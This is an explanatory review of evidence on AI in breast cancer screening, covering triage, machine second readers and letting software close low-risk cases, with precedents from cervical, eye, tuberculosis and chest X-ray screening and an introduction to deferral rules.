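Finding more cancers at screening would matter little if just as many appeared afterwards. MASAI's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, those that appear between screenings, and the researchers designed the trial to test non-inferiority. In such a trial, researchers decide in advance how much worse a new method can acceptably be, then check whether the data rule out anything worse. This margin was 20% in MASAI.

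Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, report the results after two years of follow-up. The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the machine group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit is just below the non-inferiority margin of 1.20, so the machine-supported method passed. But the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show a reduction, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

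The ratio comes from 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about four times in ten. Much of the coverage left this out. AusDoc's headline, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, stated the reduction as fact, and Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval Breast Cancer*, wrote of "significant decreases". *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the announcement from the trial's own university, Lund, listed 12% fewer interval cancers without a confidence interval. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* correctly describes the difference as nonsignificant.

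The same caution applies to the types of interval cancer. The machine group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), fewer that were larger than 20 mm (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). All three differences favour the machine group, but Gommers and colleagues present them only as descriptive results.

The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% is statistically firmer but harder to interpret. With interval cancers counted as misses, radiologists found 338 of 420 cancers in the machine group and 262 of 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have produced two groups with about the same number of cancers, but the machine group had 65 more. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, and the rest must be cancers that would otherwise have surfaced after the two years of follow-up or never surfaced. Both kinds raise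 measured sensitivity, but finding the second kind doesn't benefit the woman. Fewer advanced cancers in the machine group at the next screening rounds would be good evidence that the first kind is more common.

None of this weakens the main argument for replacing readings, which requires only that the machine remove nearly half of the readings without a material increase in interval cancers. MASAI is the best evidence so far that bears on that question.

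### Triage, scores and marks in one package

A service that wants to copy MASAI has to copy all of it, because the trial tested several changes at once. Women in the machine group had fewer readings, but their radiologists also saw a risk score and, for higher scores, marks on the image. Hernström and colleagues meant the score to influence radiologists, who should be slower to recall a woman if they know that cancer is rare at her score, and slower to dismiss a case if they know that it is common. The control group's radiologists saw neither scores nor marks, so the trial cannot show how much each change contributed.

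The saved readings in MASAI clearly come from the triage, but the additional cancers probably don't, since taking away a second reader gives each cancer one less chance of being noticed. They more likely come from the scores and marks, which either made radiologists look harder or pointed out something they had missed. A hospital that adopted the triage but hid the scores and marks, perhaps because it worried about automation bias, would have no evidence from MASAI that detection would rise or even hold steady.

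Radiologists may also find more cancers as they gain practice with the machine. In the interim analysis of about the first 80,000 women, which Sossavi and colleagues used in their review, radiologists had found 244 cancers with the machine and 203 without it, a ratio of 1.20. Subtracting those from the final totals leaves 94 and 59 among the last 26,000 women, a ratio of nearly 1.6. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with the machine and coming to trust it, but there were so few cancers in the last part of the trial that the increase could also be due to chance.

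### The machine as an independent reader

ScreenTrustCAD, at the Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, tested replacing the second reader with a machine. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) describe the study in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. Two radiologists and a commercial system, Lunit's Insight MMG, each judged the examinations of all 55,581 women, and neither radiologist could see the other's judgment or the system's while reading. If any of the three flagged a woman, two radiologists discussed her case and decided whether to recall her. The researchers could then work out which cancers each combination of readers would have sent to that discussion.

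This paired design is efficient because every combination of readers was assessed on the same cancers, whereas some of the difference between the groups in MASAI reflects chance in which women were assigned to each. The two radiologists together flagged 250 of the cancers that the service eventually diagnosed, and the first radiologist and the machine together flagged 261. The ratio was 1.04 (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), well inside a margin that allowed for a 15% loss.

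All three readers together flagged 269 cancers. Only the machine flagged 19 of these, and only the second radiologist flagged another eight. Replacing the second radiologist with the machine therefore catches 11 more cancers overall, but it misses eight that the radiologist would have caught, and the women with those cancers are worse off.

Karolinska Institutet's *More cases of breast cancer can be found with the help of AI* (2023) reports that replacing one radiologist with the machine also cut false-positive recalls by 6%. The machine alone would have sent 246 cancers to consensus and cut false-positive recalls by 55%, although two radiologists would still have confirmed each recall. Sossavi and colleagues note that using the machine alongside both radiologists found the most cancers but required 38% more consensus discussions.

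The design also has weaknesses. Two radiologists still read every woman's images, so the first always knew that a colleague would see them too. At consensus, the radiologists could see the machine's scores and outlines for every case, including those that only a radiologist had flagged. If a low score persuaded them to drop some of those cases, the result for two radiologists would look worse than ordinary double reading. The study counted only cancers diagnosed within three months, so the published comparison does not cover interval cancers. The researchers had set the machine's threshold beforehand on images from two Stockholm hospitals, including the trial hospital. They chose a level at which the machine and one radiologist would find 2% more cancers than two radiologists. Setting the threshold beforehand is sound practice, but another hospital would have to do the same with its own images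 before it could expect the same result.

### Routine use in Stockholm and Copenhagen

One radiologist and the machine have read the Stockholm hospital's screening mammograms since June 2023. The hospital introduced this arrangement without waiting for longer follow-up. Lund University reports that many other Swedish regions have started to introduce machine-supported reading.

The Capital Region of Denmark, which includes Copenhagen, adopted an arrangement closer to MASAI's. One radiologist reads the examinations that the machine rates as probably normal, and two read the rest. Detection rose by about one cancer per 1,000 women, recalls fell by 20.5% and the reading workload fell by 33.5%, according to the published results summarised in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues,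 2026). The arrangement was more cautious than the one tested in an earlier simulation on the region's own records, in which the machine closed 63% of examinations with no expert reading. Sossavi and colleagues include that simulation in their review.

The Danish figures compare women screened before the change with women screened after it, so they also reflect any other changes in the meantime, such as in the readers, the equipment or the backlog from the pandemic. The large fall in recalls needs particular caution, because recalls did not fall in MASAI. The programme does show that a large public service can run this arrangement day to day with a third fewer readings.

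### Seventeen workflows from one machine

MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD each tested one or a few arrangements, while De Vries and colleagues tried to compare many in a single population. Their study, GEMINI, took place in the Grampian region of Scotland between February and October 2023 and used Mia, a system from Kheiron Medical Technologies. All 10,889 women in the analysis had ordinary double reading by experts who could not see Mia's results. This found 106 cancers.

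One part of the study affected the women's care. When the machine flagged a case for recall and the routine process did not, two or three senior readers reviewed the case again with the machine's outlines in view. They reviewed 1,345 cases, 12.4% of all the women, recalled 55 and found 11 additional cancers, seven of them invasive. Four of the 11 had already been through arbitration, where the arbiters decided against recall.

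Grampian's readers spent no more than 30 seconds on 63% of the cases. In more than half of the cases they dismissed, earlier mammograms, which the machine had no access to, showed that the suspicious area had not changed. But the readers looked at about 122 flagged cases for each additional cancer, many more than radiologists had to with PRAIM's safety net.

All of GEMINI's results on saving work come from simulation. The researchers used the recorded opinions to calculate what would have happened if the machine had replaced the second reader under two rules. Under "triage", it replaces the second reader whenever its result matches the first reader's, whether that is to recall or not. Under "triage negatives", it does so only when both classify the case as normal, so an expert still checks every proposed recall. The researchers applied these rules at several of the manufacturer's preset thresholds,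 alone and in combination with the extra review, which gave 17 workflows. They had specified all of them before collecting data.

| Workflow | Basis | Cancers detected | Women recalled | Expert readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra review of machine-only flags | Live | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| Extra review at a stricter threshold | Simulated | 10 of the 11 additional cancers | +9.3% | +4% |
| Triage, strictest threshold | Simulated | One fewer than routine | −5.8% | −44% |
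| Triage negatives, more sensitive threshold | Simulated | Same as routine | −12.2% | −37% |
| Triage negatives plus live extra review (primary workflow) | Part live, part simulated | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |
| Three other combinations of triage negatives and extra review | Simulated or part live | +8.5% to +9.4% | −2.9% to −5.6% | −33% to −36% |

As the table shows, a service has to choose what it wants from the machine. The same software can find about a tenth more cancers, with more recalls and more work, or remove more than a third of the readings and find the same cancers as before. A service can also combine the two, using some of the effort saved on readings for the extra review. The saving depends on local practice too, since the primary workflow saves 31% if a single arbiter reviews each flagged case but 19% if three do.

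The simulated rows deserve less trust than the live one because they assume that the first reader would judge cases the same way if no second reader followed. MASAI's researchers gave their readers scores because they expected that knowing them would change the readers' behaviour. "Same as routine" also refers only to cancers that routine reading found. The three-year follow-up for interval cancers is still to come, and until then nobody knows how many cancers the machine and the first reader would both have missed.

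A coding error kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the machine. Another 1,260 examinations, about one in ten of those sent to the machine, fell outside its intended use and could not be processed. Those women would still need two expert readers, so the gains across a whole service would be smaller than the table suggests. The manufacturer had recommended recalibrating the system before the study, but time and governance rules did not allow it. The machine flagged 14.6% of examinations, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site.

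### What happens when the studies are pooled

Sossavi and colleagues combined 13 studies published up to January 2024 and grouped them by how each service or simulation used the machine. A ratio of 1 means no difference from the comparison service, which was double reading in most of the studies.

| Use of the machine | Cancers detected, ratio (95% CI) | Women recalled, ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
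| All studies | 1.01 (0.96 to 1.07) | 1.00 (0.88 to 1.15) |
| Triage | 1.02 (0.98 to 1.07) | 0.89 (0.82 to 0.96) |
| Independent second reader | 0.98 (0.92 to 1.05) | 1.12 (0.90 to 1.39) |
| Marks shown during reading | 1.31 (0.90 to 1.91) | 0.97 (0.72 to 1.31) |

They conclude that triage reliably saves work and reduces recalls, while using a machine as the second reader may only shift the work to arbitration. The triage result is less relevant to the second position than it seems. Of the five triage studies, only MASAI had an expert read every case. The other four were simulations in which the machine closed low-scoring examinations unread. MASAI was also the one clear outlier on detection, and its recalls rose slightly, so the 11% fall in recalls comes entirely from the simulations and is evidence for letting the machine close cases.

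The independent-reader group has a different problem, because three of its largest studies could record the cancers lost by removing a reader but almost none of those gained. These studies, from Australia, Denmark and a British and Hungarian collaboration, replayed old records with the machine in place of the second reader. When the machine and the first reader disagreed, the researchers used the arbiter's historical decision or, if there had been no arbitration, the second reader's original verdict. If both radiologists had passed a cancer as normal and the machine flagged it, no arbiter had seen the case, so the researchers used the second reader's "normal" and did not count the cancer as detected. All three studies found slightly fewer cancers with the machine, whereas ScreenTrustCAD, in which real radiologists discussed the machine's flags, found slightly more. Sossavi and colleagues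 themselves cite later work showing that simulated arbitration underestimates both detection and recalls.

Extra arbitration can use up much of the time a machine was bought to save, but a service can limit it by adjusting the machine's threshold. In the Australian simulation, arbitrations rose by 305% at one threshold and by 113% at a stricter one. This is probably the review's most useful finding for a service manager.

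Pooling only prospective trials does not solve the problem. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which single readers used the machine as an aid. The pooled detection ratio is 1.13 (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.55), but the review advises against using this ratio because the trials tested different things.

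### Whether the Swedish result will travel

MASAI took place under favourable conditions. Fourteen of its 16 radiologists had more than five years of screening experience, and the service used one make of mammography equipment and one AI system. The service already recalled only about 2% of women. Most participants return after 18 months to two years. Women in the United Kingdom wait three years, which gives a cancer missed by a single reader longer to grow. In the United States, single reading is the norm, so there is no second reading for AI to replace.

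ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*, which covers MASAI's final results, lists further randomised trials under way in Norway, Australia and the UK. The UK government announced the British trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), in February 2025. It planned to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites and test whether one specialist working with a machine could safely do the reading that now takes two.

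EDITH could be large enough to settle the question MASAI left open. If it compared two equal groups and found the same interval-cancer rates as MASAI, the confidence interval around the ratio of 0.88 would narrow to roughly 0.78 to 0.99, just enough to show a real reduction. In a three-yearly programme, a full count of interval cancers won't be available until three years after the last woman is screened.

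## The case for letting the machine close low-risk cases alone

In MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and GEMINI, at least one expert read every woman's images. Supporters of the third position would instead use rule-out, in which the machine alone closes the cases it scores as least suspicious.

Supporters point out that screening experts spend almost all their time on healthy women, and PRAIM's radiologists found very few cancers among the examinations the AI had tagged as normal. Workloads have also grown. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 35,000 academic radiologists whose billed work rose by 60% between 2008 and 2020. Each time an expert reads a healthy woman's mammogram, there is also some risk of a false alarm, which can lead to more imaging and a biopsy. She avoids that risk if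 the machine closes her case.

### Separate jobs for expert and machine

In July 2025, Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, made the argument more general. Their editorial in *Radiology*, *Beyond Assistance*, proposes that experts and machines stop doing the same task on the same case. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, a summary by the journal's publisher, RSNA, describes their three models for dividing the work.

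In the machine-first model, the machine starts with tasks such as gathering the relevant history from a patient's records, and a radiologist then interprets the images. In the doctor-first model, the radiologist starts, and the machine does complementary work such as drafting the report and suggesting follow-up. In the case allocation model, the machine handles some cases entirely, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

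Carey reports in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* that Rajpurkar and Topol favour case allocation. They divide it into ruling out normal cases, using a risk score to decide how many readers review each case (as MASAI did), and assigning cases by complexity. They think the machine-first model must wait until machines handle clinical context much better.

Rajpurkar and Topol doubt joint reading mainly because experts use advice badly. Besides automation bias, they describe the opposite error, automation neglect, in which radiologists give too little weight to a correct suggestion. Rajpurkar's team ran a randomised study in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that the machine alone outperformed most of them, but that showing them its output did not improve their accuracy on average. Rajpurkar and Topol add that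 unclear workflows, worries about liability and payment rules that do not reward the use of AI have slowed adoption.

This is a stronger argument against joint reading than for closing cases unread. If advice distorts an expert's judgement, a service could also solve the problem by withholding the advice. Closing a case unread removes the expert's judgement along with the bias, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how many diseased patients the machine closes whom an unaided expert would have caught. Studies of how radiologists respond to advice cannot measure that number. PRAIM's safety net, which is also a form of joint reading, seems to have worked.

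Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, draws a different lesson from the same disappointing results. He told Orenstein (2025), in *Getting Along With AI*, that they show clinicians need training to use AI well. But he also thinks a machine may do best without human oversight in some screening settings, when the examinations are almost certainly normal. Nina Kottler of Radiology Partners, an American radiology practice, told Orenstein that patients do not want machines to provide their care autonomously.

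Rajpurkar has a commercial interest in the question because he co-founded a2z Radiology AI, which develops software that looks for many conditions in one scan. He concedes that such general systems might work better alongside radiologists than the narrow tools from which the evidence of bias comes. He and Topol do not want complete automation. They call for pilot programmes that measure patient outcomes as well as accuracy and time saved.

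### Blood counts and cervical smears

Laboratories have let software close low-risk cases alone for decades. An analyser counts the cells in a blood sample, and software checks the result against preset limits, related measurements and the patient's previous result. If the result passes every check, it goes to the doctor without anyone in the laboratory looking at it. If it fails one, the software holds it, and a member of staff may examine the blood under a microscope.

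In 2005 an international group of haematologists published 41 rules for deciding when someone should examine a slide, such as when the sample is a newborn's first or a patient's platelet count is very low for the first time. Barnes, McFadden and colleagues (2005), in *The International Consensus Group for Hematology Review*, tested the rules on 13,298 samples from 15 laboratories. The rules sent 18.6% of samples to the microscope needlessly and released 2.9% without review although their slides were abnormal. Abnormalities ranged from oddly shaped red cells to the immature cells of leukaemia, so the 2.9% is not the rate of missed serious disease.

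Medicine already accepts laboratory results that no specialist has read, but those results get a later check that screening usually lacks. A blood result goes back to a doctor who ordered the test for a reason and can question a number that does not fit the patient. A normal screening mammogram result goes out by letter, and usually no one reviews the case again until the next invitation.

Cervical screening is a closer precedent, because a trained person used to search every slide for abnormal cells. The AutoPap machine was first used to check smears that people had already passed as normal. In 1998 the U.S. Food and Drug Administration approved a later version for primary screening, according to *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology*. *Validation of AI-assisted ThinPrep® Pap test screening* describes how this version could report negative slides without manual review.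 Its successor, FocalPoint, scans each slide and ranks it by how likely it is to contain abnormal cells. It marks up to a quarter of slides "no further review", and a laboratory can report these as negative and archive them. On each remaining slide, it directs a screener to ten fields of view. If the screener sees abnormal cells in any of them, someone examines the whole slide.

*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) tested FocalPoint and a rival system in Greater Manchester, using samples from 72,837 women. The laboratory read about a third of the samples only by hand. It read the other 48,271 both by hand and with a machine's help, and the more serious of the two results determined the woman's care. The main outcome was CIN2+, which means cancer or a precancerous change of at least moderate grade, and which doctors would normally treat.

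Screeners who looked where the machine directed them identified 608 of the women with CIN2+, compared with 660 when screeners searched the whole slide by hand, a relative loss of 8%. In most of the missed cases, the machine had shown the screener the abnormal cells, but the screener had not recognised them. Productivity rose by 60–80%, but Kitchener and colleagues recommended against assisted reading.

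FocalPoint did much better when it closed slides by itself. It marked 22% of its slides "no further review", and these contained ten of the 321 cases of CIN2+ in the FocalPoint group, or 3.1%. Most of the ten came from women who were not attending for routine screening. Among routine samples, the closed slides contained two of 222 cases, or 0.9%. MAVARIC therefore supports Rajpurkar and Topol's argument unusually directly, because the same trial found the machine more reliable at closing cases alone than at guiding human screeners, where it was unreliable.

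The trial also tested a rapid human review of the closed slides as a precaution. Reviewers flagged 26 slides, but none of those women had anything worse than CIN1, a mild change that usually needs no treatment. The review missed all four women among the closed slides who had CIN3, a severe precancerous change, or worse, so a quick check of machine-cleared cases may reassure a service without protecting patients.

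Doctors normally examined the cervix only if a reading had found something, so the trial could not count disease that both the machine and the human readers had missed. The 3.1% therefore measures only the loss compared with human reading, and some other women with closed slides may have had disease that nobody found. The same problem occurs in mammography.

The NHS Cancer Screening Programmes acted on the trial's result by approving "no further review", according to LabMedica's *automated cervical cancer screening technology identifies all clear samples*, which is based on a company announcement. The headline's "all clear" is too strong, given the ten cases. England has since gone further with a different method. Its laboratories now test each sample for human papillomavirus, the cause of nearly all cervical cancer, and usually examine the cells only if the test is positive.

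### Eye screening, tuberculosis and chest X-rays

Diabetes can damage the retina without causing symptoms, so people with diabetes have their eyes photographed regularly. In 2018 the U.S. Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a system that gives a result in a primary-care clinic without an eye specialist. It either refers the patient to a specialist or advises another screen in 12 months, so a negative result closes the case for a year. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) compared its results for 819 people with an independent centre's grading of detailed images. The system correctly identified 87.2% of people with more than mild disease (sensitivity) and 90.7% of those without it (specificity).

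The machine therefore closed about one in eight cases that needed a referral. That would be a poor result compared with a specialist who examined everyone, but many Americans with diabetes miss their yearly eye examination, and for them the alternative to the machine may be no examination. In Scotland's national programme, by contrast, software has done the first grading of photographs since the early 2010s, replacing paid human graders.

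Tuberculosis screening often takes place where radiologists are scarce. Since 2021 the World Health Organization has advised that software may replace human readers of chest X-rays when screening people aged 15 and over. People with high scores then have their sputum tested in a laboratory, while those with low scores usually get no further test. In *Tuberculosis detection from chest x-rays for triaging in a high tuberculosis-burden setting*, Qin, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) compared five systems on 23,954 people in Dhaka. All five outperformed the radiologists, and they could have halved the number of sputum tests while identifying more than 90% of the people with tuberculosis.

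Everyone in the Dhaka study had the sputum test, whatever the X-ray showed, so the misses it counted include people whom the radiologists would also have missed. The eye trial has the same strength, which is much harder to achieve in breast screening because nobody can biopsy every healthy woman.

Rule-out is harder for ordinary hospital chest X-rays because so many of them are abnormal. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which writes the final report on X-rays it classifies as normal. Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested such a system on X-rays from 1,529 patients in Danish hospitals. Specialists judged 1,100 of these abnormal. The machine would have closed 130 cases, 120 of them correctly. The other ten were abnormal, though only one had a finding that the specialists considered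 critical.

The ten abnormal X-rays that the machine closed were only 0.9% of all the abnormal ones, but they made up 7.7% of the closed cases. In a breast-screening programme, a machine with the same sensitivity and specificity would almost never be wrong about a case it closed. The machine also saves less work on hospital X-rays, since it closed under 9% of them. But the hospitals' own radiology reports had missed more than a quarter of the abnormal X-rays, many more than the machine did.

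### Gross, net and adjusted misses

A service that wants to close cases has to choose an operating threshold. Bernstein and colleagues propose a way to estimate the consequences of each choice, using 114,229 screening mammograms taken at the University of California, San Francisco, between 2006 and 2023. Doctors diagnosed cancer within a year of the mammogram in 864 cases (0.76%). Radiologists had recalled 716 of these women and missed 148. The researchers used Mirai, an openly available model, to score each mammogram for the risk of cancer within a year, then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms below a given score.

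They first tried a threshold of 0.20, which maximises a statistic called Youden's J:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

At this threshold, Mirai's sensitivity was 74% and its specificity 75%. It would have closed 85,220 cases, or 75% of the total, including those of 223 women who had cancer. These gross misses make up 0.26% of the closed cases, or one in 382.

The gross figure overstates the harm of the change, because radiologists had also passed 82 of the 223 women as normal. They had recalled the other 141, so the change would add a net 141 missed cancers, or 0.17% of the closed cases.

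Closing low-risk cases may also change how radiologists read the rest. They would have fewer examinations to read, and more of those would show cancer, so they might find some of the cancers they used to miss. There were 66 such cancers above the threshold. If radiologists found 30% of them, or about 20, the number of misses would fall from 141 to an adjusted 121.

At a threshold of 0.05, the machine would have closed 41,127 cases, or 36%. These included 49 women with cancer, 30 of whom radiologists had recalled. Radiologists had missed another 129 cancers among the cases they would still read. Finding 30% of those would add about 39 detections, more than the 30 lost, so Bernstein and colleagues estimate no additional misses at this threshold.

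| Threshold | Cases closed | Gross misses | Net misses | Previously missed cancers among cases still read | Adjusted misses, if experts find 30% of these | Share experts must find to break even | False alarms avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% | 3 | 2 | 147 | 42 fewer than before | 1% | 593 |
| 0.05 | 36% | 49 | 30 | 129 | 9 fewer than before | 23% | 2,444 |
| 0.10 | 56% | 123 | 75 | 100 | 45 more | 75% | 4,109 |
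| 0.20 | 75% | 223 | 141 | 66 | 121 more | Impossible | 5,803 |

The break-even column shows how much experts must improve at each threshold for the service to miss no more cancers than before. It is the net misses divided by the previously missed cancers among the cases experts still read. At 0.20, the service would miss 75 more cancers than before even if experts read the remaining cases perfectly. At 0.05, it breaks even if experts find 23% of the cancers they used to miss in those cases. If they find only 10%, it misses 17 more cancers than before.

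Bernstein and colleagues chose the 30% as an illustration and say nobody knows the true rate. The assumption is more modest than it sounds, because finding 39 more cancers would raise detection among the cases still read by less than 6%, and detection rose by far more than that in MASAI and PRAIM. But many of the additional cancers in those studies might not have surfaced for years, while all 129 in San Francisco surfaced within a year. The radiologists in MASAI also had scores and marks to help them.

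At the 0.05 threshold, the share of women with cancer among the cases still read rises only from 0.76% to 1.1%, which is probably too small a change to improve reading much. At 0.20 it rises to 2.2%, which might sharpen attention more, but too few missed cancers remain for better reading to make up the loss. Radiologists who expect to find more cancer may also recall more healthy women, which would offset some of the reduction in false alarms.

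The adjustment can also credit rule-out with improvements that have another cause. Suppose radiologists read better because they can see the machine's score. A service that showed them the score but still had them read every case would gain the 39 cancers without losing the 30. When rule-out is compared with that service, the net figure correctly measures the loss from closing cases. The adjusted figure is fair only for improvements that come from the lighter workload or the richer mix of cases.

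Youden's J is a poor way to choose a threshold here, although it is often described as the mathematical optimum. It weights a percentage point of sensitivity and a percentage point of specificity equally. With 864 cancers and 113,365 healthy cases, that means it treats closing one more cancer as balanced by closing 131 more healthy cases. Few screening programmes would knowingly accept that trade-off. Bernstein and colleagues suggest instead that regulators could set the threshold where adjusted misses reach zero, after each service has tested the machine on its own records and measured how its radiologists read the remaining cases.

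As the researchers stress, the method matters more than the particular numbers. The data come from one centre and include only women with a year of follow-up there. Mirai analysed two-dimensional images, while the radiologists also had three-dimensional ones for some of the women. Some of the 141 net misses may therefore have been visible only on images Mirai never received.

### A million Norwegian examinations

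Norway's records show how much the result depends on the machine. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* used a version of Vara, the software in PRAIM, which produces a separate score designed to identify normal cases. The examinations took place at ten centres between 2004 and 2021. Screening had found 5,977 cancers, and another 1,812 were interval cancers, counted over two years.

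| Lowest-scored share closed | Screen-detected cancers among them | Interval cancers among them | Interval cancers among cases still read | Share experts must find to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 (0.4%) | 342 (18.9%) | 1,470 | 1% |
| 70% | 107 (1.8%) | 625 (34.5%) | 1,187 | 9% |
| 80% | 200 (3.4%) | 838 (46.3%) | 974 | 21% |
| 90% | 423 (7.1%) | 1,116 (61.6%) | 696 | 61% |

If the machine had closed the lowest-scored 70% of examinations, the unread ones would have included 1.8% of the screen-detected cancers and 34.5% of the interval cancers. A supporter of rule-out could quote the first percentage and an opponent the second. The first is the share of cancers found at screening that would have gone unread, while the second concerns cancers diagnosed after a negative screening result.

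The 1.8% represents the harm the change would have done. Radiologists found those 107 cancers by reading the images, and without a reading the women would have received a normal result. In Bernstein and colleagues' terms, these are the net misses. The 34.5% covers cancers that the programme had already missed with two radiologists reading every case, so closing those 625 cases unread would have left the women no worse off.

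The interval cancers still limit how confident a woman can be in a normal result. Adding the two groups gives 732 gross misses, so about one woman in 970 with a closed case would have had a cancer diagnosis within two years. The interval cancers also show how far the machine could help experts improve. Experts get no second chance to find those it closes, but the other 1,187 remained among the cases that radiologists would still read. If radiologists found 9% of those, they would make up for the 107 lost.

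Radiologists could not have found all 1,187 cancers, since some had not yet appeared when the women were screened. But 344 of the cancers were in women whose examinations were among the 3% that the machine rated most suspicious, and finding fewer than a third of these would be enough. Even that is uncertain, because the study did not check whether the suspicious area was where the cancer later appeared.

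Interval cancers with low scores also differed in type from those with high scores. Of the invasive interval cancers in the lowest-scored 70%, 39% were of the highest grade and 19% were triple-negative, an aggressive subtype, compared with 25% and 7% in the most suspicious 3%. This suggests that many of the low-scored cancers grew quickly after the screen, too late for the machine or an expert to have seen them.

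The 107 screen-detected cancers were on average smaller than those with high scores, and the invasive ones had a median size of 10 mm. But 91 of the 107 were invasive, and at least 16 of those had reached the lymph nodes. In 12 of the 107, both radiologists had independently given a score of at least 3 out of 5, so these were not borderline cases. The researchers think the machine should most likely have scored them higher.

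At a similar workload reduction, the machine would have missed 20% of the cancers that radiologists had found in the San Francisco calculation and 1.8% in the Norwegian one. The machines, images and follow-up all differed, so this is not a fair comparison of Mirai and Vara. It does mean that a service can learn almost nothing about safety from the share of cases closed. A newer Norwegian study used a commercial system on a different type of image, three-dimensional mammograms. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, report that the system could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the screen-detected cancers. That is close to the earlier Norwegian result, though it comes from only 30,724 examinations.

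In the large study, the researchers also picked the lowest-scored 70% after every case had been scored. A working service has to set its threshold in advance and may close more or fewer cases than it intended, just as MASAI's software gave fewer top scores than planned. Accuracy also varied somewhat with the make of X-ray equipment, so a threshold may not stay safe after a hospital changes its machines.

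### What the saved time could buy

The Norwegian figures show roughly what experts achieve by reading low-scored cases. Closing 70% of the examinations would have saved about 1.4 million readings and missed 107 cancers, or one for every 13,300 readings saved. At the 25-second median that Hovda and colleagues measured for a first reading in Norway, that is about 90 hours of a radiologist's time for each cancer. The average reading takes longer than the median, so the true figure is probably higher.

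Radiologists could use those hours more productively. For each additional cancer found in GEMINI, experts reviewed about 122 examinations that only the machine had flagged. Even if three readers each spent only a minute on every examination, that would take about six hours of their combined time per cancer. A service that moved time from the least suspicious cases to the most suspicious ones would probably find more cancers in total. This is the best argument for rule-out, but it works only if the service uses the time that way. If managers keep the savings or cut posts instead, the 107 women are worse off without any benefit to others.

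The argument also depends on adding up cancers across different women. The women who benefit from extra review are different from those whose cancers went unread, and someone who thinks every participant is owed an expert's attention will not be satisfied by a better total. They would compare it with a service in which experts read every case and review the suspicious ones again. Such a service would find the most cancers where there are enough radiologists, but it is not realistic where women wait months for a result or nobody is available to read the images.

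*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review of 21 studies, concludes that a negative result from a machine should not by itself rule out a significant finding. It notes that a high negative predictive value can coexist with poor sensitivity for subtle abnormalities. Of the San Francisco mammograms closed at the 0.20 threshold, 99.7% were free of cancer, but the closed cases included a quarter of all the cancers. Mirai still left fewer cancers unread than closing the same share of cases at random would have. At the 0.20 threshold, where it closed 75% of the mammograms, it left 223 cancers unread, compared with about 645 for random closure. At the 0.05 threshold, it left 49, compared with about 311.

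Eighteen of the review's 21 studies were retrospective, as are both mammography calculations above. Bernstein and colleagues propose an experiment to test how radiologists would actually read the remaining cases, by having them read the same examinations first without the machine and then with it at several rule-out thresholds.

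## The case for assigning each case by a learned rule

A rule-out threshold depends only on the machine's score, not on whether an expert would do better on the cases the machine closes or passes on. Supporters of the fourth position want a service to consider whether the machine or the expert is more likely to be right about each case, and whether the difference is worth the expert's time. A computer can learn to estimate this from past cases for which the service has the machine's output, the expert's decision and the eventual diagnosis.

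The machine's uncertainty is a poor guide to which cases an expert should review, because those cases may be just as hard for the expert. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the hypothetical example of a machine that detects melanoma but does badly on the kinds that lack pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising those kinds, patients do better when the machine makes the diagnosis despite its uncertainty.

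A weaker judge can also improve a stronger one. *L2D-Clinical* (Kondadadi and Ortega, 2026) describes a small program that looks for drug side effects in medical sentences. When it passed 7% of sentences to a language model that was less accurate overall, the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, rose from 0.911 to 0.928, although the test used only 500 sentences.

Supporters also argue on mathematical grounds that the best possible assignment of cases cannot be worse than having the expert read everything or having the machine decide everything, because both of those are possible assignments. But real services have to estimate whether the expert or the machine is better on each case, and bad estimates can cancel the advantage.

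### From Chow's rule to a fallible expert

The simplest rule for deferral takes its name from C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition in the 1950s. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1 and that passing a case on costs a fixed amount c. If the machine gives its most likely answer a probability of p, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so deciding costs 1 − p on average. The machine should decide only if that is no more than c:

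decide if p ≥ 1 − c

With c at 0.1, the machine decides when it is at least 90% sure.

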